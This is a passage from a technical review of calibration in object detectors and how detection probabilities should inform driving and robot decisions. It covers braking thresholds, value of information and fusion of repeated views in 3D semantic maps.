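Another apparent success was due to a poorly trained baseline. On Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes with about 3,000 training images, Cal-DETR had a D-ECE of 8.4, compared with 13.8 for plain Deformable DETR. With larger images and four times as much training, the plain detector's D-ECE fell to 2.9 and Cal-DETR's to 4.0. The plain detector's average precision also rose from 26.8 to 36.1.

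A further experiment compared the effects of different parts of the method, using LaECE0 on COCO. Ordinary temperature scaling fitted on the right dataset reduced the error only from the raw detector's 12.7 to 12.5. Leaving out low-scoring boxes and fitting each class separately reduced it to 10.6. Adding the shift, which turns the method into Platt scaling, gave 9.6, and isotonic regression gave 7.7.

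They then corrected the scores of 14 detectors with very different designs. The raw LaECE0 ranged from 10.6 to 34.4, and after isotonic regression it ranged from 6.7 to 8.9. Faster R-CNN went from 27.0 to 8.6, and the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO from 13.8 to 7.7. Accuracy hardly changed. On LVIS, a dataset with about 1,000 classes, many of them rare, the calibration errors fell only from about 25 to 17.

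The average gap for single detections shrank much less than the gap for groups. For Deformable DETR, the single-detection gap fell from 27.1 to 23.1. A correction makes the scores right on average but adds no information about any particular box.

*Correctness Metric Matters* accepts this result and concludes that calibration during training is worthwhile only for errors that later rescaling cannot repair. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*. They gave a detector of people in infrared images the temperature difference between each person and the surroundings, which raised its ECE from about 0.05 to 0.142. Temperature scaling of the scores removed most of the increase due to the absolute temperature scale, but the increase due to matching each temperature to its own target remained.

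### Results on current detectors

Recent measurements differ on which kind of detector has the most reliable scores. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared detectors on driving images and found that the YOLO models had consistently low ECE, Faster R-CNN had an ECE of 0.2017 in clear weather, and DETR had the largest error. The Faster R-CNN figure is close to the 19.2 points that Küppers and colleagues measured six years earlier, which suggests the design itself tends towards overconfidence.

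The DETR result contradicts Huseljic and colleagues, who found DETR better calibrated than Faster R-CNN on every unshifted dataset they tried, once they had removed Faster R-CNN's duplicates. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* may explain the difference. It shows that DETR learns to make one well-calibrated prediction for each object and to push the scores of its other predictions for that object close to zero, so the measured error depends on which predictions are counted. Huseljic and colleagues counted all 100 predictions per image. Most of these are confident, correct predictions of background, which probably lowered the average error. A ranking of detectors by ECE is therefore of little use to readers who don't know the cutoff and the matching rule.

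Changing the training labels has helped modestly. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) fine-tuned RT-DETR and YOLOv8 on soft labels, which spread probability over several classes when the correct class is uncertain, and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on one-hot labels. For RT-DETR, soft labels consistently improved the ECE and brought the predicted class distributions closer to the labelled ones. The second improvement is more relevant to downstream models because it concerns every class. The gains were limited, possibly because both detectors' loss functions and settings were designed for one-hot labels.

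Several detectors can also be combined, but the result depends on how their scores are merged. Suppose three of five networks detect a cell in a microscope image with a score of 0.9 and the other two detect nothing. Keeping the highest score gives 0.9, while averaging over all five gives 0.54. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) merges scores so that they reflect how many networks detect the object, which prevents a few high-scoring networks from producing a high merged score alone. The merged score still needs checking against labelled images, because networks trained on similar data can make the same mistake.

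## When does uncertainty about an object change the best decision?

Uncertainty about an object changes the best decision when its possible identities require different actions and their probabilities are near the point where the planner should switch actions. That point depends on how bad each mistake is. If hitting a person is 100 times worse than braking unnecessarily, a car should brake once the probability that the object is a person reaches about 0.01, well below the default cutoffs of common detectors.

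### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a planner has the class probabilities P(h) for an object and knows the cost C(h, d) of taking action d when the true class is h. It should choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of d = Σ_h P(h) × C(h, d)

*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) calls this choice the Bayes decision and points out that the actions need not correspond to the classes. For example, a car only has to choose between keeping its speed, slowing down and braking hard, which it can do without settling whether the object on the road is a bag, a box or a person.

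Suppose that keeping speed costs 0 for a bag, 5 for a box and 100 for a person. Slowing down costs 0.3 for a bag or a box and 20 for a person, and braking hard costs 1 for a bag or a box and nothing for a person. Here are the expected costs for three objects that a detector labels "bag, 0.95":

| Bag | Box | Person | Keep speed | Slow down | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | **0.25** | 0.30 | 1.00 |
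| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.20 | **0.50** | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 1.29 | **0.95** |

The best action differs in each of the three cases, although the top label and its score are the same. With only a one-hot label, the car would keep its speed in all three.

With two actions and two outcomes, the rule reduces to a threshold. Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's path, c_FP the cost of braking needlessly (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of failing to brake for a person (a false negative). Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, and driving on has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Braking is cheaper when

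p > p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If needless braking has a loss of 1 and hitting a person has a loss of 100, the threshold p* is 1/101, or about 0.01. In an example from *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false positive has four times the loss of a false negative, so p* is 0.8. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that a planner with only a calibrated score can do no better than compare that score with p*.

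The threshold will be wrong if the costs used to calculate it are wrong. If hard braking risks a collision from behind and its true cost is 10, p* rises to 0.09. The probability compared with the threshold should be the chance that at least one person is in the path. Ten independent detections, each with a 0.005 chance of being a person, are individually below the original threshold, but the chance that at least one is a person is about 0.05, so the car should brake.

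### Three ways to miss the right action

In each of the following cases the car drives on when it should brake:

| What goes wrong | True probability of a person | Cost of driving on | Cost of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner gets only the top label, "no person" | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.95 |
| A cutoff of 0.25 deletes the detection | 0.20 | 20.00 | 0.80 |
| The detector reports 0.005 | 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.97 |

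Passing on the full class probabilities fixes the top-label failure, but fixing the cutoff failure requires a lower cutoff. Using a cutoff c on a calibrated score implies that a miss is (1 − c)/c times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is 1 for a cutoff of 0.5, 3 for 0.25 and 19 for 0.05. A default of 0.25 in a driving system therefore implies that hitting a pedestrian is only three times as bad as braking for nothing, a view that few people who use that default would defend.

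Neither change helps when the detector reports a probability of 0.005 and the true rate is 0.03. The planner receives a probability and applies the rule correctly, but it still drives on, with an expected loss of 3 instead of 0.97.

### Calibration near the threshold

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derived the exact cost of this kind of error. Let q be the true rate among cases that receive a given score. If the score and q fall on opposite sides of p*, the average loss is

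(c_FP + c_FN) × |q − p*|

If they fall on the same side, the loss is zero. In the braking example the loss is 101 × (0.03 − 1/101) = 2.03, which is the difference between 3 and 0.97.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can therefore rank detectors in the wrong order. Suppose one detector gives every box a 0.90 chance of being a person when the true rate is 0.70. Its ECE is 0.20, but the car should brake at either probability, so the error doesn't change the decision. Another detector gives every box a 0.005 chance when the true rate is 0.03. Its ECE is only 0.025, but it makes the car drive on when it should brake, which adds 2.03 to the expected loss per decision.

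A low ECE limits the loss from miscalibration, but only weakly when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that acting on miscalibrated scores adds a loss of at most the ECE when the penalties c_FP and c_FN are scaled to sum to 1. If braking needlessly has a penalty of 1 and failing to brake has a penalty of 100, the limit is 101 times the ECE. Even an excellent ECE of 0.01 guarantees only that the added loss is at most 1.01 per decision, and a car that always braked would never lose more than 1. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise describes ECE as only a loose upper bound on decision loss.

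Rossellini and colleagues propose a replacement, Cutoff Calibration Error, the largest total error over any interval of scores. It is easier to estimate than ECE from a limited sample, and it suits decisions that depend on whether a score passes a threshold. But its guarantee uses the same scaled costs, so it has the same weakness here. If the planner's costs are known, it is probably better to collect labelled boxes with scores near p* and count how many contain a person.

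Measuring how often low-scoring boxes contain a person takes many labels. If none of 300 labelled boxes contains a person, the true rate could still be about 0.01, since a rate of 0.01 would produce such a sample 5% of the time. Published results on score correction offer little help, because Kuzucu and colleagues left low-scoring boxes out of their tests.

A change in the prior also changes when the car should brake. If the odds of an object being a person are four times higher outside a school than in the training images, and people look the same in both places, the car should brake when the detector's probability of a person reaches 0.0025 rather than 0.0099.

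Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that a planner can move its threshold instead of correcting the scores, if the true rate never falls as the score rises. Moving the threshold requires the same labelled data as correcting the scores. Neither method separates near and distant objects that share a score. For example, equal numbers of nearby and distant boxes might score 0.02, with people making up 4% of the nearby boxes and none of the distant ones. A planner that uses only the score would brake for every box, at an average loss of 0.98. A planner that also used distance would brake only for the nearby boxes, at an average loss of 0.48.

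### When the top label is enough

In the braking example, the top label leads to the wrong action only when the probability of a person is between 0.01 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the label is "person" and the car brakes, and below 0.01 the car should drive on anyway. If a detector's calibrated probabilities rarely fall in that range, passing them to the planner will rarely change the car's action.

Acting on the top label also works as well as using the probabilities when there are only two classes and both mistakes are equally bad, because p* is then 0.5. With more classes, the top label is enough if the best action is the same for every plausible class. For example, if an object in a car's lane is a pedestrian with probability 0.6 and a cyclist with probability 0.4, the car should brake either way, although the difference may matter for predicting where the object goes next. The label is also irrelevant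 when something else already determines the action, as when the car is stopping for a red light.

### Weighting two manoeuvres by existence probability

A car has more choices than braking fully or not at all. Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, designed a planner to handle phantom objects, false detections that typically disappear within half a second. An ordinary planner treats every detected object as real, so a phantom makes the car brake or swerve and then return to its earlier plan when the phantom disappears.

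Their planner works out two manoeuvres together. Manoeuvre A ignores the doubtful object and manoeuvre B yields to it. Both must begin with the same short stretch of motion, which is the only part that the car will carry out before it plans again. After that stretch they can diverge. The planner minimises a weighted sum of their costs:

J = w_A × J_A + w_B × J_B

If the existence probability p already allows for the detector's errors, the natural weights are w_B = p and w_A = 1 − p, and J is the expected cost. Taş and Stiller also include the detector's rates of true and false results:

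w_A = (1 − p) × p_TN + p × p_FP
w_B = p × p_TP + (1 − p) × p_FN

For example, if p is 0.3 and the rates are 0.9 for true positives (TP), 0.1 for false positives (FP), 0.95 for true negatives (TN) and 0.05 for false negatives (FN), then w_A is 0.695 and w_B is 0.305. If p is already calibrated, using these rates counts the detector's errors twice.

A simplified case shows why the car reacts smoothly. Suppose the ideal deceleration is 0 if the object is a phantom and 4 m/s² if it is real, and the penalty is the squared difference from the ideal. If the object is real with probability p, the single deceleration with the lowest expected penalty is 4p. When p is 0.3, this is 1.2 m/s², so the car slows a little while it waits for the next few images.

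Such a compromise would be dangerous if the weights were the only protection against a collision, so Taş and Stiller add a condition that applies whatever the existence probability p. Throughout the shared stretch, the car must be able to brake fully and stop before the nearest position that the object could occupy. At 10 m/s with full braking of 8 m/s², the stopping distance v²/2a is 6.25 m. Whether p is 0.01 or 0.99, the car may approach the object at that speed while more than 6.25 m of clear road remains, and then it must brake. A phantom that appears inside the stopping distance therefore still causes an emergency stop. The condition also doesn't protect a real person whom a score cutoff has removed from the list.

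The 2020 paper describes a concept and has no experiments. Taş, Brusius and Stiller (2023), in *Decision-theoretic MPC*, tested a later version that can use the existence probability directly as a weight. (Model predictive control, or MPC, means planning a few seconds ahead, carrying out the first part and planning again.) In one simulation, a vehicle with an existence probability of 0.5 appeared 15 m ahead, moving at 2 m/s. The new planner reacted more gently than a conventional planner that assumed the vehicle was real, whether the vehicle disappeared after 0.3 seconds or persisted. The stopping condition became a chance constraint, which requires the car to be able to stop in time with at least a chosen probability, given the errors in measured position and speed. This condition still applies while the object's existence is unresolved.

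This evidence is thin. The phantom test compares speed curves for one situation and does not count collisions. Taş and colleagues also drove a real car at a junction, but the other vehicle transmitted its position by radio, so the test did not involve detector errors. They considered only two manoeuvres at a time, and planning over many steps with changing beliefs is a larger problem.

### The value of information

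A planner can also postpone the choice and look again, with a sharper image or a slower and better detector. The value of information is the expected saving from choosing an action after seeing the new result instead of before:

value = (lowest expected cost now) − (average of the lowest expected cost after each possible result)

It is zero if every possible result leads to the same action. Uncertainty therefore matters to a decision only if resolving it could change the action. In the braking example, a perfectly reliable second look would remove the whole expected cost, so its value is the smaller of (1 − p) × 1 and p × 100:

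| Probability of a person | Entropy (bits) | Best action now | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | Drive on | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | Brake | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | Brake | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | Brake | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | Brake | 0.10 |

Entropy is highest when the probability is 0.5, but a second look helps the decision most when the probability is near 0.01. A system that uses its extra computation on the objects with the highest entropy would therefore choose the wrong objects.

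A second detector can also make mistakes. Suppose p is 0.03 and the second detector raises a false alarm 2% of the time when no one is there. If it misses 5% of people, a negative result lowers p to 0.0016 and the car can drive on. The expected cost falls from 0.97 to 0.17, so the second look is worth 0.80. If it misses 40% of people, a negative result lowers p only to 0.012, still above the braking threshold. The car then brakes whatever the second detector reports, so the second look is worth nothing.

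On average, information cannot make a planner's decisions worse if the planner combines it correctly with what it already knows, but real systems often use information less well. In an example from *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026), a decision maker who ignores an observation has an average loss of 0, while one who reacts to it without considering what it implies about unseen factors has a loss of 0.02.

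Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measured how often better perception makes a driving decision worse. They ran the same YOLOv8 detector on images 320 and 640 pixels wide, passed the detections to a simple braking controller and scored each command against the labelled scene. On 3,376 frames from nuScenes, a collection of city driving recordings, the sharper image changed the loss in only 273 frames, and in about 40% of those it made the loss larger. Using the sharper image everywhere still reduced the total loss by 16%. On a larger set of 34,149 frames, the reduction was only 1%, with a confidence interval from −18% to +17%. An ideal selector, given advance information about where the sharper image would help, could have removed 31% of the loss while using it on at most one frame in five.

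These results do not contradict the theory. Cong and Luong scored single frames, not averages over what the planner could have expected. The new detections replaced the old ones instead of adding to them, and the controller followed a fixed rule. It received only detections above a cutoff of 0.25 and treated them as real, so a false detection at 0.26 could cause hard braking. A controller that used calibrated probabilities might be less affected by false detections, but Cong and Luong did not test one.

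Cong and Luong also tried using the detector's own uncertainty to choose which frames should get the sharper image. This did no better than random choice in any of their main tests. Methods trained on how the sharper image changed the braking loss did better than random, which suggests that the choice has to take the planner into account.

### Estimating the gain from resolving uncertainty

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, bring the planner in by simulation. Their system, SIGMA, decides when a car should send an image to a large vision-language model in the cloud, which recognises more kinds of objects but takes time to answer. A detector on the car flags every object that scores below 0.8 as possibly unknown. The system then estimates the expected planning gain:

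EPG = average over sampled scenes of (J_base − J_scene) / J_base

J_base is the cost of the best plan when the planner enlarges every obstacle to allow for uncertainty about its position. The system obtains J_scene by drawing a plausible position for each obstacle and planning again. If the new plans cost about as much as the cautious one, knowing the positions would not help. The car calls the cloud only if the reduction in plan cost exceeds the costs of the call and the delay by a set margin, and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

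Chen and colleagues describe EPG as an approximation of the value of information, but it is rather one-sided. Because the cautious plan already avoids enlarged obstacles, learning their true positions will almost always improve the plan. EPG therefore measures how much excess caution about detected objects worsens the plan, and does not include the benefit of discovering an object that the detector missed. The calculation also leaves out class probabilities, since the samples differ only in position.

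The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared SIGMA with a car that never called the cloud and one that called it at fixed intervals. These are the average finish times in seconds:

| Test | No cloud | Fixed intervals | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unknown objects in two clusters, 6 m/s | 25.94 | 24.09 | 22.35 |
| No unknown objects, 3 m/s | 42.47 | 42.31 | 43.00 |
| One unknown object, 3 m/s | 48.05 | 44.02 | 44.86 |
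| Two unknown objects, 3 m/s | 55.36 | 47.60 | 45.44 |
| Junction with an unknown moving truck | Always failed | 23.40 | 17.28 |

In the test with two clusters, SIGMA called the cloud twice and the fixed schedule called it four times. At the junction, SIGMA made an extra call while following the truck and then overtook, which accounts for most of the 26% saving. With one unknown object or none, it was slightly slower than the fixed schedule.

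Part of SIGMA's advantage over calling the cloud at a fixed interval comes from chance in the timing of the calls. When Chen and colleagues changed the interval from 5 to 5.5 seconds in the test with two clusters, the finish time fell from 24.09 to 23.53 seconds, which closed about a third of the gap to SIGMA. They did not compare SIGMA with a car that calls the cloud whenever its detector is uncertain, so their results don't show whether estimating the planning gain is worth the added effort.

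SIGMA has no theorem about the planning gain. Its only probabilistic guarantee is that each enlarged obstacle contains the object's true centre with at least a chosen probability, provided the predicted position errors are right. On KITTI, a set of German driving recordings, the predicted uncertainty had a correlation of 0.41 with the actual error. This correlation is useful for ranking objects by difficulty, but it does not show that the probabilities are calibrated.

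### Probing a planner with hypothetical objects

A detector's uncertainty cannot direct attention to an object that produced no detection. Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, avoid this problem by finding out where an unseen object would matter. Their method, Decision-Guided Speculative Perception (DGSP), has four steps:

1. Run a detector on a small version of the image, 320 pixels on its long side, and compute the planner's action.
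2. Insert a hypothetical object at each of many positions on the road, and record the positions where it would change the action.
3. Run the detector at higher resolution on the part of the image that covers those positions, and around the detections that justify the current action.
4. Update the scene and repeat until there is nothing new to check.

The test planner keeps its speed, decelerates or brakes hard, depending on the deceleration needed to stop before the nearest obstacle, with thresholds at 1.0 and 3.5 m/s². For a car at 10 m/s and a stationary obstacle, these correspond to distances of 50 m and 14 m, ignoring the safety margin. A car that is keeping its speed must therefore check its lane out to 50 m. If it is already decelerating, only an object within 14 m would change its action. If it is braking hard, another object would not change its action, so it only needs to check that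 the obstacle it is braking for is real.

Cong and colleagues compared the resulting action with a reference, the action that the planner would take if the detector processed the whole image at 960 pixels:

| Dataset | Small image alone agrees with reference | DGSP agrees with reference | Pixels used, as share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 92.7% | 98.7% | 22% |
| Argoverse 2 | 85.3% | 98.2% | 25% |
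| Argoverse-HD | 78.8% | 97.5% | 27% |

There is little room for improvement, because the reference's own output stays the same on only 98.7–99.2% of frames when the image shifts by one pixel. DGSP's advantage was largest in frames where detection on the small image missed the object that should determine the action. There, DGSP agreed with the reference 13 to 17 percentage points more often than a detector run on the whole image at 512 pixels, even though that detector used more pixels.

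Checking the detections that justify the current action mattered more than searching for unseen objects. The full method corrected 87–92% of the cases in which the small image led to a different action from the reference. Removing the search lowered that share by 5 to 11 points, while removing the check on existing detections lowered it to 39–44%.

Measured against human labels, DGSP braked needlessly less often than the reference, but it caught slightly fewer of the episodes that required braking (64.8% on average, compared with 67.9%). If errors are weighted as in the braking example, the extra misses would outweigh the reduction in needless braking. But the difference may come from the threshold settings. When Cong and colleagues tuned the thresholds separately for each system, DGSP missed 80 episodes in total and the reference missed 89, with no significant difference in needless braking.

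They also prove that DGSP returns exactly the reference action under four conditions:

- Objects that would not change the action individually do not change it together.
- The action stays the same if the planner drops any of the detections that DGSP did not count as justifying it, even if one more object appears where it would not matter by itself.
- The detector finds the same objects in part of an image as it finds there when it processes the whole image.
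- The checked regions contain every object in the reference scene that could change the action.

The two conditions on the planner hold exactly for braking controllers that respond to the most demanding object, and for planners that choose among fixed paths by the worst obstacle on each. The two conditions on the detector hold only approximately for real images, and the system does not check them while driving. The theorem guarantees only that DGSP takes the same action as the reference, so if the detector misses a child at 960 pixels, DGSP can satisfy all four conditions and still drive on.

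DGSP can still probe a planner that follows the expected-cost rule, but the guarantee does not hold, because such a planner violates the condition that objects which don't matter individually don't matter together. With a threshold of 0.0099, the car won't brake for one object with a 0.006 probability of being a person, but it will brake for two independent ones, because the probability that at least one is a person is about 0.012.

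## How should repeated views of one object be combined?

A camera on a moving car or robot may see the same object hundreds of times. Successive images are usually near-copies, so multiplying their evidence, which would be correct for independent views, turns weak evidence into near-certainty. Averaging the class probabilities avoids most of this problem but makes too little use of views that are independent. Calibrating the detector on single images does not guarantee that the combined probabilities are calibrated, so a user has to check them against labelled objects.

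### Updating a belief with each new view

Suppose that an object's class c is fixed and the camera takes images I_1, I_2 and so on. By Bayes' rule, the belief after n images is

P(c | I_1 … I_n) ∝ P(I_n | c, I_1 … I_n−1) × P(c | I_1 … I_n−1)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each class's value by the sum over all classes gives probabilities. The last factor is the belief before the new image. The other factor simplifies to P(I_n | c) if the views are independent given the class, meaning that once the class is known, the old images give no more information about the new one.

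A classifier outputs the posterior P(c | I_n), not the likelihood P(I_n | c). A second use of Bayes' rule converts one into the other by dividing out P_train(c), the frequency of the class in the training data:

P(I_n | c) = P(c | I_n) × P(I_n) / P_train(c)

P(I_n) is the same for every class and cancels out, which leaves the update

new belief in c ∝ (classifier's probability of c / P_train(c)) × old belief in c

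Omidshafiei, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Noise Inference for Robust Real-time Probabilistic Object Classification*, derive this rule for a robot that sees one object repeatedly. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) calls the division the "scaled-likelihood trick" and uses it to predict lane changes.

The division can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that 90% of the training examples are cars and 10% are cyclists, and that two independent views each give 0.5 for both classes. For this classifier an even output is strong evidence, because the image has to look nine times more like a cyclist to cancel out the nine-to-one majority of cars. Dividing by the training frequencies gives 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for car and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for cyclist, a ratio of 1 to 9. Each view multiplies the odds by that ratio:

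| | Car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Before any view | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After one view | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After two views | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the two outputs gives a 50% probability of a cyclist instead of 90%. Multiplying them by the starting belief as well gives 10%, because that belief, which favors cars, is then counted three times.

The starting belief can differ from the training data. On a road where cars and cyclists are equally common, the same two views would raise the probability of a cyclist to 90% and then to 98.8%.

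The division changes nothing if the training set contains equal numbers of each class, as it did in the lane-change study. *Recursive classification of satellite imaging time-series* (2023), which tracks land cover, sets all class frequencies equal when it has no labelled training data. This is a reasonable fallback, but it brings back the original error if the classifier's training data was skewed. If a user has corrected a detector's scores on labelled images, the division should use the class frequencies of the detections in those images, because the corrected probabilities match them. Correcting the scores before dividing is also safer for detectors trained with focal loss, whose raw scores may not match the class frequencies of any dataset.

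### Double counting

*On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of combining views that are not independent. A model sees an object from 50 nearby positions and each time gives 0.49 to one class and 0.51 to the other. Multiplying the probabilities raises the odds for the second class to (0.51/0.49)^50 ≈ 7.4, or a probability of 88%. If the 50 images carry no more information than one, the probability should stay at 51%. With a camera that takes 30 images a second, the combined probability would reach 88% in less than two seconds and 98% in just over three.

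Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, point out that detector outputs from repeated views of one object are independent only given both the object and its surroundings. For example, a reflection that makes a window look like a door in one image will do so in the next image too. They expect no new information after a handful of images if the robot and the scene are both still.

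Even weak correlation between views greatly reduces the information gained from many images. If each view's evidence is roughly normally distributed and every pair of views has a correlation of ρ given the true class, n views carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 50 views carry as much information as 8.5 independent views, and no number of views can carry more than 10 independent views would.

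Multiplication is also sensitive to outliers. The table compares it with three other rules for two classes that were equally common in training. Each entry is the combined probability that the object is a pedestrian.

| Rule | 50 views at 0.51 | 10 views at 0.7 | 10 views at 0.7 and one at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.88 | 0.9998 | 0.32 |
| Geometric mean | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
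| Share of top labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The geometric mean multiplies the n views, takes the nth root and rescales the result to sum to 1. Like the average, it ignores how many views there are, so ten views at 0.7 stay at 0.7 even if they are independent and justify near-certainty. Counting top labels is the worst choice for 50 views at 0.51, because it discards the uncertainty before combining the views. None of these three rules removes the training frequencies. In the car and cyclist example, both means would give 50%.

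### Calibrated images and overconfident maps

Marques and colleagues measured the effect of these rules on 3D maps of rooms. They used ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans made with a colour and depth camera. Their segmentation networks give class probabilities to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. A mapping program divides the room into small cubes called voxels, finds the pixels that show each voxel in each image, and combines those pixels' class probabilities.

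The most common way to combine views, called the recursive Bayesian update, multiplies the detector's outputs without adjusting them. This treats the posteriors as likelihoods and the views as independent, which are the two errors described above.

They tested two networks, Segformer, which uses colour only, and ESANet, which also uses depth. For each network they fitted a temperature on 21 scans, in the ordinary way, to calibrate the pixels (2D). They then fitted another to calibrate the voxels of the finished map (3D). These are the calibration errors with the multiplication rule on 100 other scans:

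| Network | Temperature fitted to | Pixel error | Voxel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segformer | Nothing (raw output) | 0.124 | 0.451 |
| Segformer | Pixels | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Segformer | Map | 0.546 | 0.176 |
| ESANet | Nothing (raw output) | 0.187 | 0.292 |
| ESANet | Pixels | 0.159 | 0.294 |
| ESANet | Map | 0.656 | 0.177 |

Calibrating the images barely changed the maps. Calibrating the maps cut the voxel error by more than half for Segformer and by 39% for ESANet, but made the single images far worse.

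Temperature scaling divides the logits by T, which raises every class probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. Multiplying n scaled views is therefore the same as raising the original product to the power 1/T. With T = 50, fifty views at 0.51 combine to 0.51, but a single view at 0.9 also becomes 0.51, which is useless to anything that reads one image at a time. A system that uses both single images and a map therefore needs a separate correction for each. One temperature also can't suit every voxel. With T = 50, five independent views at 0.9 would combine to only 0.55, although they justify near-certainty.

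To measure error, Marques and colleagues group voxels by confidence and true class, then average over the classes so that walls and floors do not dominate. Under this measure, a calibrated model can have a large error. Suppose a model always gives 0.6 to pedestrian and 0.4 to cyclist, and those are the true frequencies. Its confidence is always 0.6, but its accuracy is 1 on pedestrians and 0 on cyclists, so the gaps are 0.4 and 0.6 and the average error is 0.5. The figures in the table are therefore useful for comparing methods but do not give the usual gap between confidence and accuracy.

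Marques and colleagues also compared multiplication, counting top labels, averaging and the geometric mean, each with and without corrections fitted to the map. They fitted the corrections on 79 scans, tested on 100, and plotted accuracy against three calibration measures, including the Brier score. Averaging generally did well. Temperature scaling helped somewhat and reduced accuracy only slightly, but using a separate temperature for each class often greatly reduced accuracy for modest gains in calibration.

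The paper's own method, GLFS, learns the rule for combining views from data. One learned number sets the balance between averaging and multiplying, and another sets how much the number of views counts, from not at all (a geometric mean) to fully (plain multiplication). A table of learned weights sets each pixel's influence according to its predicted class, its distance from the camera and the angle of the surface. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the finished map plus a penalty for miscalibration. GLFS usually beat the other methods on accuracy or calibration.

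### Finding objects with a better map

In the same paper, Marques and colleagues tested whether better maps help a robot. The agent has to find a named kind of object, such as a chair, in simulated homes from the HM3D dataset. They changed how an existing agent, PEANUT, combined Segformer's outputs, then tuned each version on 500 episodes and tested it on 500 others.

The agent succeeded in 60.4% of episodes when it averaged views, and in 59.6% both when it multiplied them and when it used PEANUT's original kind of map. The difference is four episodes in 500, and the standard error of each figure is about 2.2 percentage points, so the test does not support the paper's conclusion that better calibration raises the success rate. With perfect segmentation the agent succeeded in 72.4% of episodes, so recognition errors that no combining rule removed lowered its success rate far more than the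 choice of rule did.

The experiment's design also left little room for calibration to affect the results. The agent decided it had found its target when the map's confidence passed a threshold, and Marques and colleagues tuned that threshold separately for each version. Perez-Lebel and colleagues showed that, for decisions in general, moving the threshold can have the same effect as correcting the scores. A harder test would use a planner that weighs how bad different mistakes are and can't be retuned for each version.

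### Later evidence on combining outputs

Later work supports the diagnosis but does not repeat the experiment. According to the 2025 survey *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping*, fusing views as independent observations is still a widely used principle.

Gah and Owusu (2026), in *Representation Before Weighting*, combined two models on ScanNet200, a version of ScanNet with 200 classes. One model labels 3D points directly. The other labels photographs, and they project its labels onto the points. Calibration reduced one model's ECE from 29.2% to 1.5% and the other's from 43.3% to 0.7%. Yet weighting each model by its calibrated confidence scored 34.5 on an accuracy measure out of 100, slightly below the 34.9 for a plain average. They used calibration to set the weights and did not measure how well calibrated the combined output was, so this is related evidence and not a replication.

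The amount of information that each model passed on mattered more:

| Passed on by each model | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Top label only | 28.5 | – |
| Top 20 classes | 35.5 | 35.8 |
| All 200 classes | 34.9 | 36.2 |

If both models rank "book" second behind different wrong labels, combining their full lists of class probabilities can still give "book", but combining only their top labels cannot. In a scene that Gah and Owusu chose as an illustration, combining top labels recovered one of 23,723 points on books, and averaging the top 20 classes recovered 53%. Averaging the top 20 classes worked better overall than averaging the full list, but the full list worked better for the rarest third of the held-out classes. A planner that must account for rare classes should probably keep the full list.

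Averaging reduces double counting but does not eliminate it. In *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built an artificial dataset in which view A identifies class 1, view C helps to identify class 2, and view B nearly repeats A. They averaged A and C, then added two copies of B. For class 1, confidence rose by 5.6 percentage points while accuracy fell by 0.4. For class 2, accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 11.2, because the copies diluted C, the only useful view. The same problem arises when a car follows a cyclist for ten seconds and then its camera records the bicycle from the side for one second, because 10 of every 11 images in the average show the less informative view from behind.

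Wang and colleagues give less weight to views whose evidence is similar. When they added four duplicate views to each of four real datasets, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points with their method and by 7.5 to 35.7 points with four others. Their "views" were mostly different measurements of one item, such as the shape and texture of a leaf. However, similar evidence is a doubtful sign that views are redundant. Two cameras on opposite sides of a junction that both report a cyclist also give similar evidence, and their agreement should count in full.

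### Discounting views from nearby positions

The position of the camera is a better guide to redundancy. Velez and colleagues wanted a robot to decide whether a door or sign was really there, so their two classes are "object" and "no object". They assume that a new view is independent of the earlier ones with probability a, and otherwise adds nothing. The update is

new belief = (a × P(score | class) / P(score) + 1 − a) × old belief

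In the simpler version of the method, *a* is the distance to the nearest earlier viewpoint divided by 3 m, capped at 1.

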